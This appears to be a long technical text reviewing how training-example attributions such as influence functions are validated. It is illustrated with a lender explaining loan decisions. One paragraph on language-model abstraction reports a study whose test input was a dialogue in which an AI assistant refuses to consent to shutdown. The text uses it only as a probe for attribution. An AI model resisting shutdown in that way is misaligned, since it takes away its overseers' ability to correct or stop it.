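One way to make that comparison is to ask whether an applicant's own scores predict the effect of an intervention better than the average scores for her class do. The lender could remove a group of borrowers, retrain, and measure the change $\Delta_t$ in the loss on each applicant. Let $\hat\Delta_t$ be the change predicted from her own scores and $\bar\Delta_{c(t)}$ the change predicted from the average scores of other applicants in her class. The advantage of the individual explanation is

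$$1-\frac{\sum_t(\Delta_t-\hat\Delta_t)^2}{\sum_t(\Delta_t-\bar\Delta_{c(t)})^2}$$

This measure is 1 if the individual scores are perfect, 0 if they are no better than the class average, and negative if they are worse. Its squared errors are similar to the "infidelity" that Yeh and colleagues defined for feature attributions, which is the expected squared difference between an explanation's predicted effect of changing the input and the actual effect.

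Individual scores can be less accurate than the class average even when they differ in the right direction. Suppose the scores for borrower R predict changes of 6 for Ana and 2 for Ben, and the average for people with their predicted class is 4. If retraining without R changes their losses by 5 and 3, the individual scores and the class average are all off by 1. The individual scores correctly show that R matters more for Ana, but they double the actual difference. If both changes were closer to 4, the lender would be more accurate giving Ana and Ben the class average.

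Individual scores could also beat the class average just because they reflect how well the model fits each applicant. If the model fits an applicant well, all her scores are small, so they contain information about her loss even when the order of the borrowers is the same for everyone. Multiplying the class average by the relative length of each applicant's gradient gives a harder baseline. Individual scores can beat it only if they capture which borrowers matter more to an applicant than to others in her class.

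### What the published tests reward

Besides the randomisation test, Hanawa and colleagues used the two tests already described in connection with RelatIF, which they call the identical-class test and, for the randomly merged classes, the identical-subclass test. They ran all three on images, texts and tables, using logistic regressions and neural networks:

| Score | Randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
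|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of raw inputs | Failed | 67% | 62% |
| Cosine of last hidden layer | Passed | 89% | 64% |
| Cosine of all hidden layers | Failed | 87% | 74% |
| Influence functions | Passed | 37% | 31% |
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 99.6% | 75% |

A method could pass the identical-class test by showing everyone in a class the same training example from that class. On the subclass test, using one example per group would match only 20% of the test inputs if each group contained five equally common classes. But comparing raw inputs, which doesn't involve the model, did twice as well as influence functions on this test. Explanations can therefore score higher on the subclass test by differing between individuals in ways that have nothing to do with the model.

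Hanawa and colleagues also explain why the cosine of gradients almost always finds the right class. For logistic regression, it is a product of two cosines:

$$\cos(r,r')\cdot\cos(x,x')$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the two inputs, and $r$ and $r'$ are their residuals, the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. The first factor is never negative when the labels match but can be negative when they differ. In a convolutional network, this factor alone scored around chance on the subclass test. It helps select the class, but telling members of a class apart requires the rest of the gradient.

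Gu, Shen and colleagues (2023) set out four requirements for a list of training examples in *IAEval*. The list should be *sufficient*, so that a model trained only on it makes the same prediction as the full model. It should be *complete*, so that models trained on lower-ranked examples no longer make that prediction. It should be *stable*, so that similar test inputs have similar lists. It should also be *plausible*, which they measure by how closely the list resembles the test input. They compared the cosine of internal representations, the cosine of last-layer gradients and representer points on two English and two Chinese text datasets. They left out influence functions because of the computation required.

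Models trained on the top 100 examples from either cosine method agreed with the full model on 98% to 100% of test inputs, compared with 28% to 56% for 100 random examples. The test also needs a class-average baseline, because a model trained on 100 examples with the same label will predict that label for almost any input. A list of typical members of the predicted class could therefore do just as well as the individual lists.

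To measure stability, they took the 100 most similar pairs among their 100 test inputs and calculated how much each pair's top-1,000 lists overlapped. The second column below is the overlap expected by chance, which is 1,000 divided by the number of training examples.

| Dataset | Chance | Representations | Gradients | Representer points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, English reviews | 1.5% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 66.0% |
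| MNLI, English sentence pairs | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.04% | 31.8% |
| ChnSentiCorp, Chinese reviews | 10.4% | 30.5% | 30.7% | 57.4% |
| LCQMC, Chinese sentence pairs | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 44.0% |

Representer points come out as by far the most stable method, but mostly because they lack instance sensitivity. Gu and colleagues found that 98% of the top-ranked examples on LCQMC came from a small set with unusually large gradients, which rank highly whatever the test input is. Of 100 examples they checked from this set, 26% had the wrong label, compared with 5% of examples drawn from the whole training set. Comparing the overlap for similar pairs with the overlap for dissimilar pairs would distinguish real stability from this insensitivity.

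The cosine methods have the opposite problem on the English sentence pairs, where similar test inputs shared no more of their lists than expected by chance. This may be because the most similar pairs among only 100 inputs are not very similar. The choice of measure also matters. Spearman correlations for the same pairs were below 0.05 for all three methods, including representer points, because agreement at the top of a ranking barely affects a correlation over the whole ranking.

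Overlapping lists also made worse training data. For each explanation method, Gu and colleagues combined the top ten examples for each of 500 inputs, keeping duplicates, and trained a new model on these 5,000 examples. Accuracy on the 500 inputs averaged about 87% for both cosine methods and 41% for representer points, compared with 90% for training on the full data.

### Similarity search and the objection to it

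To find different and relevant examples for each person, the lender could look up the borrowers whose internal representations are closest to that person's. Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, compared this kind of similarity search with influence functions in BERT models for film reviews and sentence pairs. Similarity search produced more varied top examples, whereas influence functions tended to rank the same high-loss examples at the top. Similarity search was also much faster, taking less than a ten-thousandth of a second per review, compared with about five minutes for influence functions over the top five layers.

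For 50 test inputs, the top 50 or 500 training examples were removed and the model was retrained. The table shows the average fall in the probability of the original prediction, in percentage points. The influence functions here cover only the final layer.

| Removed by | Reviews, 50 | Reviews, 500 | Sentence pairs, 50 | Sentence pairs, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
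| Similarity (distance) | 2.8 | 54.0 | 10.2 | 26.6 |
| Similarity (cosine) | 7.2 | 43.0 | 8.8 | 30.6 |
| Influence functions | 5.4 | 52.6 | 4.2 | 40.7 |
| RelatIF | 7.1 | 53.7 | 6.8 | 34.7 |

No method is best on every measure. Similarity search does better than influence functions when the researchers remove 50 sentence pairs, but worse when they remove 500. In another test, on wrong predictions caused by word overlap, both kinds of similarity search and RelatIF found training pairs with an average overlap of 55% to 56%. Ordinary influence functions found pairs with an average overlap of 43%, only slightly more than the 40% for random pairs.

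Resemblance to the test input can make an explanation plausible without making it faithful to the model. For example, the cosine similarity of raw inputs returns similar-looking examples even for an untrained network. Pezeshkpour and colleagues caution that similarity doesn't necessarily reflect influence. This concern is partly addressed by their retraining results, in which removing the similar examples did change the predictions. But they used random removal as the control. Removing 500 typical examples of the predicted class might also have lowered its probability, so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the effect was specific to each test input.

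Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, tried to measure relevance in terms of gradients instead of appearance. They check how well a weighted average of the selected examples' gradients $g_j$ reproduces the test input's gradient $g$:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big\|g-\sum_j w_j g_j\big\|^2},\qquad w_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_j=1$$

This ratio is in decibels, so 0 dB is no better than guessing a gradient of zero. In small language models with up to about a billion parameters, the ten examples that shared the most words with the test input scored +22 dB. Ten random examples scored −2.6 dB, and the ten most influential scored between −22 and −23 dB. Even the ten least influential examples did better than random ones, at −0.1 dB.

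Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the most influential examples are less relevant to the test input than random ones. The formula suggests a narrower conclusion, because some of the gap between the most and the least influential examples may come from the lengths of their gradients. Since the weights must add up to one, the average can't shrink a set of long gradients that point in much the same direction. Examples with gradients near zero score close to 0 dB whether they are relevant or not.

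They checked the score by training the model for one more step on the selected examples. Across all selections, relevance barely correlated (0.09) with how much this step supported the original output. Among selections above 0 dB, the correlation was 0.58. They call relevance necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, because a text with the right words may have had no effect during training. Similarity search is therefore a useful baseline for influence functions, but a list of similar borrowers needs the same retraining check as a list of influential ones before the lender can present it as the reason for a prediction.

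### Do examples help people judge a prediction?

An explanation that passes these tests might still not help the person reading it. People who use a model's advice well accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, argue that measuring this requires knowing what people would have decided without the advice. Researchers can then count how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right resist incorrect advice.

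In their experiment with 274 participants, adding feature attributions, examples or both to the advice did not improve reliance on it. Explanations that included examples seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret, but participants who saw them relied more on wrong advice. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes the same danger in earlier studies. In one with over 1,500 participants, people who saw explanations were more likely to accept the model's recommendations, even wrong ones, and did not perform significantly better than people who saw only the model's confidence.

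Other studies found that examples helped. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people who saw examples were more accurate on two prediction tasks than people alone or the model alone, while people who saw feature attributions were not. The examples helped them accept correct advice without making them less accurate when the advice was wrong. Casolin and colleagues question whether people would get the same benefit if the task didn't make them think aloud or otherwise engage with the explanation.

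Evidence from medicine is also mixed. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help and 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimates. It fell to 14.3 days when they also saw which parts of earlier images the model had compared with the new one, but this further improvement was not statistically significant. The clinicians became slightly more confident, but their trust in the model and reliance on it did not change significantly. Some did worse with the explanations. Clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand predicted who would improve.

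Ten participants are too few to rule out a modest benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several, explanations by example were associated with better results, both in the clinicians' opinions and on objective measures. The evidence for feature attributions was mainly that clinicians liked them. The reviewers call the research as a whole methodologically fragile.

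These results apply only indirectly to influence functions. Casolin and colleagues describe example-based explanations as similar cases, and Nicolson and colleagues used parts of images as prototypes, so neither study shows how people respond to influential examples that look nothing like the test input. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) included rankings of training examples in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to rely on planted signals and studied whether explanations would reveal this to users who didn't know what to look for. As the title indicates, they doubt that explanations would.

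A better control group would help show whether people benefit from an explanation being specific to one individual. In an experiment reported in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), 1,150 participants learned to predict an image classifier's decisions. One group saw uninformative explanations, to check whether merely having an explanation made people pay more attention. This group did worse than people who saw no explanation. The lender could run a similar experiment in which one group sees Ana's own list of borrowers and another sees the average list for her class. If both groups judged equally well whether the prediction about her was right, the individual list would have no advantage for them, even if retraining had confirmed its scores.

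## Whether explanations show global or local reasoning in the model

Even if retraining confirms the lists of borrowers for the refused applicant and her neighbour, the lists alone don't show whether the lender's model judges each applicant on separate grounds or applies one rule to everyone. Inferring separate grounds from different lists, or one rule from identical lists, requires a further premise about how the scores behave. It also requires clear terms, because researchers use "local" and "global" for several different things.

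### What "local" and "global" can refer to

| What the words describe | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the explanation | One prediction | A whole population |
| Kind of feature score | Gradient | Gradient times input |
| Object of study | One trained model | The training procedure, over many models |
| Effect of a training example | On one prediction | On the whole model |
| Size of the change to the data | A slight change of weight | Removal of a large group |
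| The model's grounds | Different for different inputs | The same for all inputs |

"Global" and "local" most commonly refer to an explanation's scope. Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, call LIME and integrated gradients local because each explanation covers a single prediction, while global methods report how much a feature matters across a population. A global explanation in this sense can misdescribe a model whose reasons vary between inputs. If a higher income raises the logit for half of the applicants and lowers it equally for the other half, the average score for income is zero, even though the model uses income for everyone.

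Yeh and colleagues call the gradient a local feature score and the gradient times the input a global one, and they note that other researchers use the terms differently. Their usage is odd for a linear model, where the "local" score is the same for everyone and the "global" score differs from person to person.

*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction between local and global separately to inputs and to models. Influence functions explain one prediction of one trained model. Other methods involve retraining on many subsets of the data to measure what the training procedure tends to produce for one test input, so they are local with respect to the input and global with respect to the model. Koh and Liang used "local" in a different sense when they wrote that influence functions measure local changes. They meant very small changes in the weight of training examples,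 and they left open how to predict the effect of a whole subpopulation, such as all the patients from one hospital.

Only the last row of the table concerns the model's reasoning, and it needs a definition. Every trained model is a single function, so in a trivial sense every model applies one rule. Suppose past borrowers who earned 10 and 20 thousand defaulted, and those who earned 40, 50 and 60 thousand repaid. A nearest-neighbour model predicts that each applicant will have the same outcome as the past borrower with the closest income. This is clearly case-by-case reasoning, yet it gives exactly the same predictions as the rule "everyone who earns more than 30 thousand will repay". The nearest-neighbour model and the rule differ only in how they depend on the data. If the lender deletes the borrower who earned 40 thousand, the nearest-neighbour model's threshold moves to 35 thousand, while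 a threshold that a manager wrote into the software would stay at 30. Anyone who claims that a model applies one rule should therefore name the rule and specify whether it concerns the features that the model responds to or the training examples that it depends on.

### When the scores hardly vary

Similar scores across applicants do not show that a model follows a single rule. The nearest-neighbour model looks up different borrowers for different applicants, yet both kinds of explanation consist entirely of zeros for almost every applicant. This is because deleting any one borrower changes the predictions only for applicants who earn between 25 and 35 thousand, and the gradient with respect to income is zero everywhere except at the threshold.

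Similar lists can also come from the method, as when a few outliers dominate the rankings for most test inputs. And scores can be uniformly small because many similar examples taught the model the same thing. Suppose one parameter $\theta$ stands for the effect of a missed payment, $n$ borrowers have the feature and a target of 1, and a penalty pulls the parameter towards zero with the force of one example. Training minimises

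$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\theta-1)^2+\theta^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \theta=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

With 100 borrowers, $\theta$ is 0.99. Removing one of them lowers it by 0.0001, and removing all of them lowers it to zero. The 100 single effects add up to only about a hundredth of the effect of removing them all. With a single borrower, $\theta$ would be 0.5, and removing him would lower it to zero.

Small, widely spread influence scores can come from memorisation as well as from a general rule. A model that has memorised one borrower's record, repeated 100 times in the training data, would show the same even spread as a model that has learned a pattern from 100 different borrowers, because the calculation is the same in both cases.

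Influence scores also depend on the data a model was trained on, even when the finished model is the same. The earlier model predicts an income of 40 thousand for everyone, and removing the top earner from its training data lowers that prediction to 30 thousand. A model trained on five people who each earn 40 thousand makes the same prediction, but removing any one of them doesn't change it. Since the two finished models are identical, the difference in their influence scores can't reflect a difference in how they predict a new person's income.

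To infer a single rule from similar scores, the lender needs evidence that the scores would have differed if the model had used different grounds for different applicants.

### When the scores vary

Even a linear model, which applies one rule to every input, can produce explanations that differ between inputs. The lender's classifier uses the same two multipliers for every applicant. For the applicant with an 82% chance of repaying, income contributed +2.5 and the missed payment −1.0, so income mattered most. For someone who earns 20,000 and has missed four payments, the contributions are +1.0 and −4.0, so missed payments matter most. A lender that looked only at the largest contribution might report that the model judged one person on income and the other on payment history. The gradient of the logit gap would show the single rule, because it is the same for every applicant. The gradient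 of the probability varies, as it did between the applicants at 82% and 50%.

Influence scores can also vary between predictions when the model applies a single rule to all of them. In the earlier logistic regression with a rare feature, borrowers A and B had equal scores for an applicant without the feature, but B's score was 51 times A's for an applicant who had it. The model used the same coefficients for both applicants, but whether an applicant had the feature determined which coefficients affected the prediction, and therefore which borrowers' records mattered.

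The lender needs evidence that the scores would have stayed much the same if the model applied one rule to everyone before inferring case-by-case reasoning from varying scores. With most methods, the scores would vary even under one rule, unless the lender first adjusts for differences in the applicants' features and for noise between training runs.

### A kernel machine and a network on the same fish

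Two models can reach the same answer on different grounds. Koh and Liang drew this conclusion from their two classifiers of dogs and fish, which both recognised the test image of a fish. The support vector machine had a radial basis function kernel, which weights each training image by a similarity of the form

$$e^{-\gamma d^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the pixel values of the two images and $\gamma$ is a constant. The similarity drops quickly, from 1 for identical images to 0.37 where $\gamma d^2=1$ and 0.0001 where it is 9. As one would expect, influence fell with distance, and training images far from the test image had almost none. For the neural network, some of whose most helpful images were dogs, the scores had much less to do with pixel distance. Koh and Liang judged from the two most helpful images for each model that the network had picked up the distinctive features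 of clownfish, while the kernel machine had matched images superficially.

The result for the kernel machine is easy to trust because its formula already implies that it relies on nearby images. The interpretation of the network has no comparable confirmation and rests on a few images and one test input. Support from varied training images also may not indicate local reasoning. Training only the top layer amounts to fitting a logistic regression on fixed features, so the network applied one set of weights to every image, even though images of either dogs or fish could help or harm the prediction.

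### Predictions that depend on one training image

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) gives the best evidence that image networks rely on individual cases for at least some predictions. The paper tests a theory of why networks memorise. According to this theory, many images belong to rare subpopulations with perhaps one representative in the training set. A network can recognise other members of such a subpopulation only if it memorises that representative. It can't tell useful rare images from mislabelled ones, so it memorises both.

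They define the influence of training image $i$ on test image $j$ by retraining:

$$\Pr[\,j\text{ correct}\mid\text{trained with }i\,]-\Pr[\,j\text{ correct}\mid\text{trained without }i\,]$$

A positive value means the training image is helpful. If $j$ is the training image itself, the same formula measures memorisation, which is how much the network's ability to predict the label depends on training with that label. Direct estimates for 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained thousands of networks on random subsets containing 70% of the data, and compared the networks trained with an image to those trained without it.

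They then looked for pairs of images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation value of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| Dataset | Pairs | Test images involved | Share of test set | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

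Removing the influential training images from CIFAR-100 and retraining lowered accuracy on the affected test images from 72% to 45%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.5 percentage points, and the affected images accounted for 2.4 of those points, so the removed images had mainly supported predictions on those particular test images. Influential pairs of training and test images with influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs taken together. More than 80% of the influential pairs were below that level, and most of these showed similar-looking objects from different sets of photographs.

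So the same network can depend on a single training case for one input and on no single case for another, and calling the whole model local or global would hide this. The predictions for the other 91% of CIFAR-100 test images do not necessarily follow a general rule. Several similar training images could together support a prediction without any of them reaching the threshold, just as no single borrower mattered when 100 showed the same pattern. The search also covered only pairs from the same class, so it would have missed a dog image that helped the model classify a fish.

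As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all the data, kept its internal representations, and retrained only the last layer on the subsets. The number of training images with a memorisation value above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38, because the representations had already encoded the memorised labels. The shortcut still produced 457 influential pairs, but the researchers saw no resemblance between the images in most of them. Many studies compute influence scores for the last layer only, to save time. A lender that did so could overlook the individual records its network had memorised and conclude that the network applied one rule.

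### Abstraction in language models

A language model's answer may come from a passage with the same words or from something more general. The 2023 paper *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* compared models with 810 million and 52 billion parameters. One test input was a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the small model, the 20 most influential texts shared short strings of words with the dialogue, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the large model, the most influential texts included a scene in which a ship's computer is sorry that the crew can't stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

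Other inputs showed the same pattern. For a word problem about selling hair clips, an influential text for the small model discussed a lawsuit involving clips on an elevator, while one for the large model calculated average numbers of friends. For a binary search in Python, the large model's most influential texts included a Java version of the same algorithm. Simple facts were an exception, since even the small model's most influential texts often contained the answer.

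The influence was also spread over many texts, so the paper concludes that typical behaviour does not come from memorising a handful of passages. But influence could also be spread this way if the model had memorised a passage that occurs many times in the training data. The thematic match is better evidence, although the paper skipped some of the top-ranked texts when choosing which to display. A training text had a noticeable influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer, and reversing their order reduced the influence almost to zero. This limits how abstract the large model's grounds can have been, because someone who had learned a fact as a fact would not need to have read it in one particular order.

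In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) made the comparison needed to support the inference from similar scores. They scored 5 million documents from the training data of two language models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions, which involved two-step arithmetic, finding the slope between two points or solving a linear equation. If a model applies one procedure to all slope questions, a document that helps with one of them should help with the others.

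In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document's score for one mathematical question predicted its score for another of the same kind well. Scores for most pairs of factual questions were not correlated, so the method can return different documents when questions need different information. Ruis and colleagues also repeated the analysis with questions that resembled the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation. Surface similarity is therefore less likely to explain the result, though some of the correlation did seem to come from how the models laid out their steps.

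They also searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in the data, but the documents containing them ranked lower. Documents that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or as a formula, ranked in the top 100 for 16 of 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one.

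Ruis and colleagues discuss the opposite interpretation, that the models relied on rare documents containing the answers, which they could have missed because they scored only a sample of the training data. They consider this unlikely for sums with small numbers, given the relevance of the documents they did find, and describe their results as "evidence, and not proof". One of their measurements supports the opposite interpretation. They had expected influence to be more concentrated in a few documents for facts than for mathematics, but in the larger model it was slightly more concentrated for mathematics, possibly because of noise. They checked by retraining that influential examples affect accuracy, but only in a fine-tuned model, so they have not shown that removing the documents on slopes would make the models worse at calculating slopes.

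### Removing a pattern and training again

Sindlinger and colleagues (November 2026) started with such a removal. They removed every training sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then trained one model on the full data and another on what remained. They kept only the test sentences that the full model got right and the other got wrong, because for these they could reasonably say that the full model had learned the answer from the removed sentences. They then tested whether they could find the removed sentences again using influence scores from the full model.

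The GPT-2-style models were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Each test paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. The table shows the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the pattern or fact being tested, for the best of three influence methods in the largest models. It also shows the share for BM25, a standard search method that matches words.

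| What the model had learned | Example | Precision in the top 10 | Compared with word matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars | 86% | Better |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore | Up to 51% | Better |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself | 30% | Worse (word matching found 100%) |
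| Facts, general corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | At most 35% | Better |
| Facts, Wikipedia | The same kind | At most 26% | Better |

Precision may be low because the method picked the wrong sentences, or because the model learned from a wider range of sentences than the researchers removed. For grammar, most of the selected sentences that lacked the full pattern were still partly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could support "The boy hurt himself". A model with a general rule about agreement would draw on such sentences, but selecting them would lower the method's measured precision.

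Sindlinger and colleagues also checked whether the sentences that contained the pattern used the same word as the test sentence. For words that need a negation, about 30% used a different word, so a sentence with "ever" could support one with "anymore". That suggests the model learned a rule covering several words. For reflexives and question words, the share was under 3%, which looks like the model learned word by word. However, the ranking subtracts the influence on "herself" from the influence on "himself". If a sentence helped with both words by teaching agreement in general, its influence could partly cancel out, leaving mainly sentences that contain "himself".

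Facts were harder to isolate. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on the Wikipedia facts by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, and just 261 of the 3,221 facts were predicted correctly by the full model alone. Of the ten most influential sentences for each of these 261 facts, 66% named only one of the fact's two entities, for example Paris without France, and 19% named both. A few others stated the same relation for a different country, or contained words like "capital of" without either entity.

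The experiment doesn't show whether the model stored the link between Paris and France as a fact or guessed it from how often it had seen each name. To remove a fact, the researchers deleted the sentences that named both entities and also those that named only one, if that entity was rare enough. But they counted a sentence as a hit only if it named both. Some of the 66% may therefore be among the sentences whose removal made the model forget the fact. Retraining once without the joint mentions and once without the single ones would separate their effects. The researchers also used one training run per model size and deliberately chose patterns that seemed likely to depend on specific sentences.

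*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (October 2026) tested whether the less direct sentences matter. Its researchers trained five small language models on Wikipedia and computed influence scores for 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain it, then retrained. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 points more than after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Sentences that contained the pattern made up at most 34% of the 60,000 most influential sentences overall, and less than 19% for all but one pattern.

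The researchers chose the influential sentences using one set of test sentences and measured the damage on another, so the evidence they removed had supported the pattern in general. They also measured the damage to the other 14 patterns, which shows how far different patterns relied on the same evidence. Removing a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 when they removed another pattern's evidence. When the other pattern was related, such as a second kind of agreement, the average loss was 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 for unrelated patterns. The models seem to have relied on something wider than single sentences but narrower than a general competence in grammar. The largest losses were mostly for patterns the models had not learned well to begin with, so the result may be weaker for rules they had learned well.

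### Planting the rules

The missing premises are about how a method's scores would look if the model reasoned differently. Researchers can test this by building models whose reasons for a prediction they know. Yolcu and colleagues describe one such test. They add the same mark to some training images of one class, so that the network learns to associate the mark with that class. They then mark test images from all the other classes and keep those that the network now assigns to the marked class. The network is evidently using the mark for these images, so a good explanation should rank a marked training image first. A random method would do so about 3% of the time.

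This test plants one rule, and a method that returned the same marked image for every test input would pass it perfectly. It can establish that a method finds the right grounds, but not that the method would notice if the grounds differed between individuals. For that, the lender would need several kinds of model, trained on the same application forms with different invented outcomes:

- In some, two or more missed payments lead to default for everyone.
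- In others, missed payments decide the outcome at city branches and income decides it at rural ones.
- In a third kind, a number of borrowers have random outcomes, which the model can only memorise one by one.

Before scoring anything, the lender would have to check that each model had learned what it was meant to learn, because a network may fit the data another way. The lender could change the number of missed payments on a form and see whether the prediction changes only at city branches. Retraining without the rural borrowers should also remove the income rule and leave the city predictions mostly unchanged.

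The lender could then count how often the scores vary between individuals of the same class in each kind of model, after allowing for variation between training runs. These counts show how far an observation about the real model should shift its opinion. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{case by case}\mid\text{vary})}{P(\text{one rule}\mid\text{vary})}=\frac{P(\text{vary}\mid\text{case by case})}{P(\text{vary}\mid\text{one rule})}\times\frac{P(\text{case by case})}{P(\text{one rule})}$$

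Suppose influence scores vary in 18 of 20 models that reason case by case, and in 12 of 20 that apply one rule. Finding that a model's scores vary would multiply the odds of case-by-case reasoning by only 1.5. Scores hardly vary in the remaining 2 case-by-case models and 8 single-rule models, so finding that they hardly vary would multiply the odds of a single rule by 4. If the method let outliers dominate every list, scores would hardly vary in either kind of model, and both factors would be close to 1.

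These factors would hold only for models like the planted ones. Invented rules tend to be simpler than those a network learns from real borrowers, and simpler rules may be easier to find. The lender could check this by adding a small group of invented borrowers who follow a planted rule to its real data, then testing whether the scores still reveal that rule among everything else the model has learned.

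## When scores are unstable or misleading

Even if planted rules show that a method works on average, the lender still has to rely on the scores from one network, trained once. Those scores can change if the lender picks a deeper network, a new random seed or slightly different data. People who want a different explanation can sometimes produce one.

### Depth, width and weight decay

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) first tested networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. They used the Iris dataset, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. For the test flower with the highest loss, they removed a sixth of the training flowers one at a time, each time continuing training from the finished parameters, and compared the measured effects with the influence scores. In a network with one hidden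 layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network's layers from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deepening the network to eight layers also lowered it considerably.

Errors in approximating the inverse Hessian can't explain these results. Basu and colleagues attribute them partly to the curvature of the loss, which increased with network depth. A linear extrapolation becomes inaccurate sooner when the loss curves more sharply.

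They then tested larger image networks, removing the 40 training images with the most influence on each test image. The table shows rank correlations.

| Network | MNIST, highest-loss test image | MNIST, median-loss test image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss test image | CIFAR-10, same test image, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
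| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Deeper networks mostly did worse. Weight decay had no consistent effect on CIFAR-10, where it helped LeNet and ResNet-50 but hurt the other two. The correlation also varied with the test image, from 0.38 to 0.92 across high-loss test images in a small network like the one Koh and Liang had used. So a lender that checked the scores for one applicant could not assume they were equally accurate for the next. In that small network, the scores were also much less accurate for training images that ranked lower in influence.

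On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. They doubted that retraining could provide a reliable comparison at this scale. When they trained the network for two more passes through the full data, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of removing one training image.

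### Faults in the validation procedure

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of depth or width. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing. However, they retrained only the top layer after each removal, so their result may not apply when the other layers are retrained too. The paper's text also reports that curvature increases significantly with network size, but a figure caption reports no difference.

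They also object to measuring accuracy by rank correlation, because it ignores the size of the effects. In two of their experiments the correlation was about 0.85, but the estimates resembled the measured effects in only one of them. As an extreme example of how this can happen, suppose the scores predict that removing each of four borrowers will change an applicant's loss by +4, +3, +2 and +1, and the actual changes are +0.04, +0.03, +0.02 and −5. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1, even though the fourth borrower has the largest effect and the score predicts the wrong sign for it.

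Another objection is that retraining from the finished parameters may not lead to a nearby minimum, as it is supposed to. During retraining, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST network had left the minimum where the scores were computed. A single example also matters less in a large dataset. Removing one of the 150 flowers in Iris takes away 0.7% of the data, while removing one of the 60,000 digits in MNIST takes away 0.002%.

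These objections weaken the evidence that depth and width caused the failure on Iris, but they don't show that the scores work in large networks. In their own tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Epifano and colleagues found a significant correlation only for a small fully connected network on MNIST, and the correlation dropped sharply as the number of parameters grew. They conclude that the flawed procedures provide no evidence that the explanations are inaccurate. A lender that wants to rely on the explanations still needs evidence that they are accurate, which flawed procedures can't provide.

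### Chance in training

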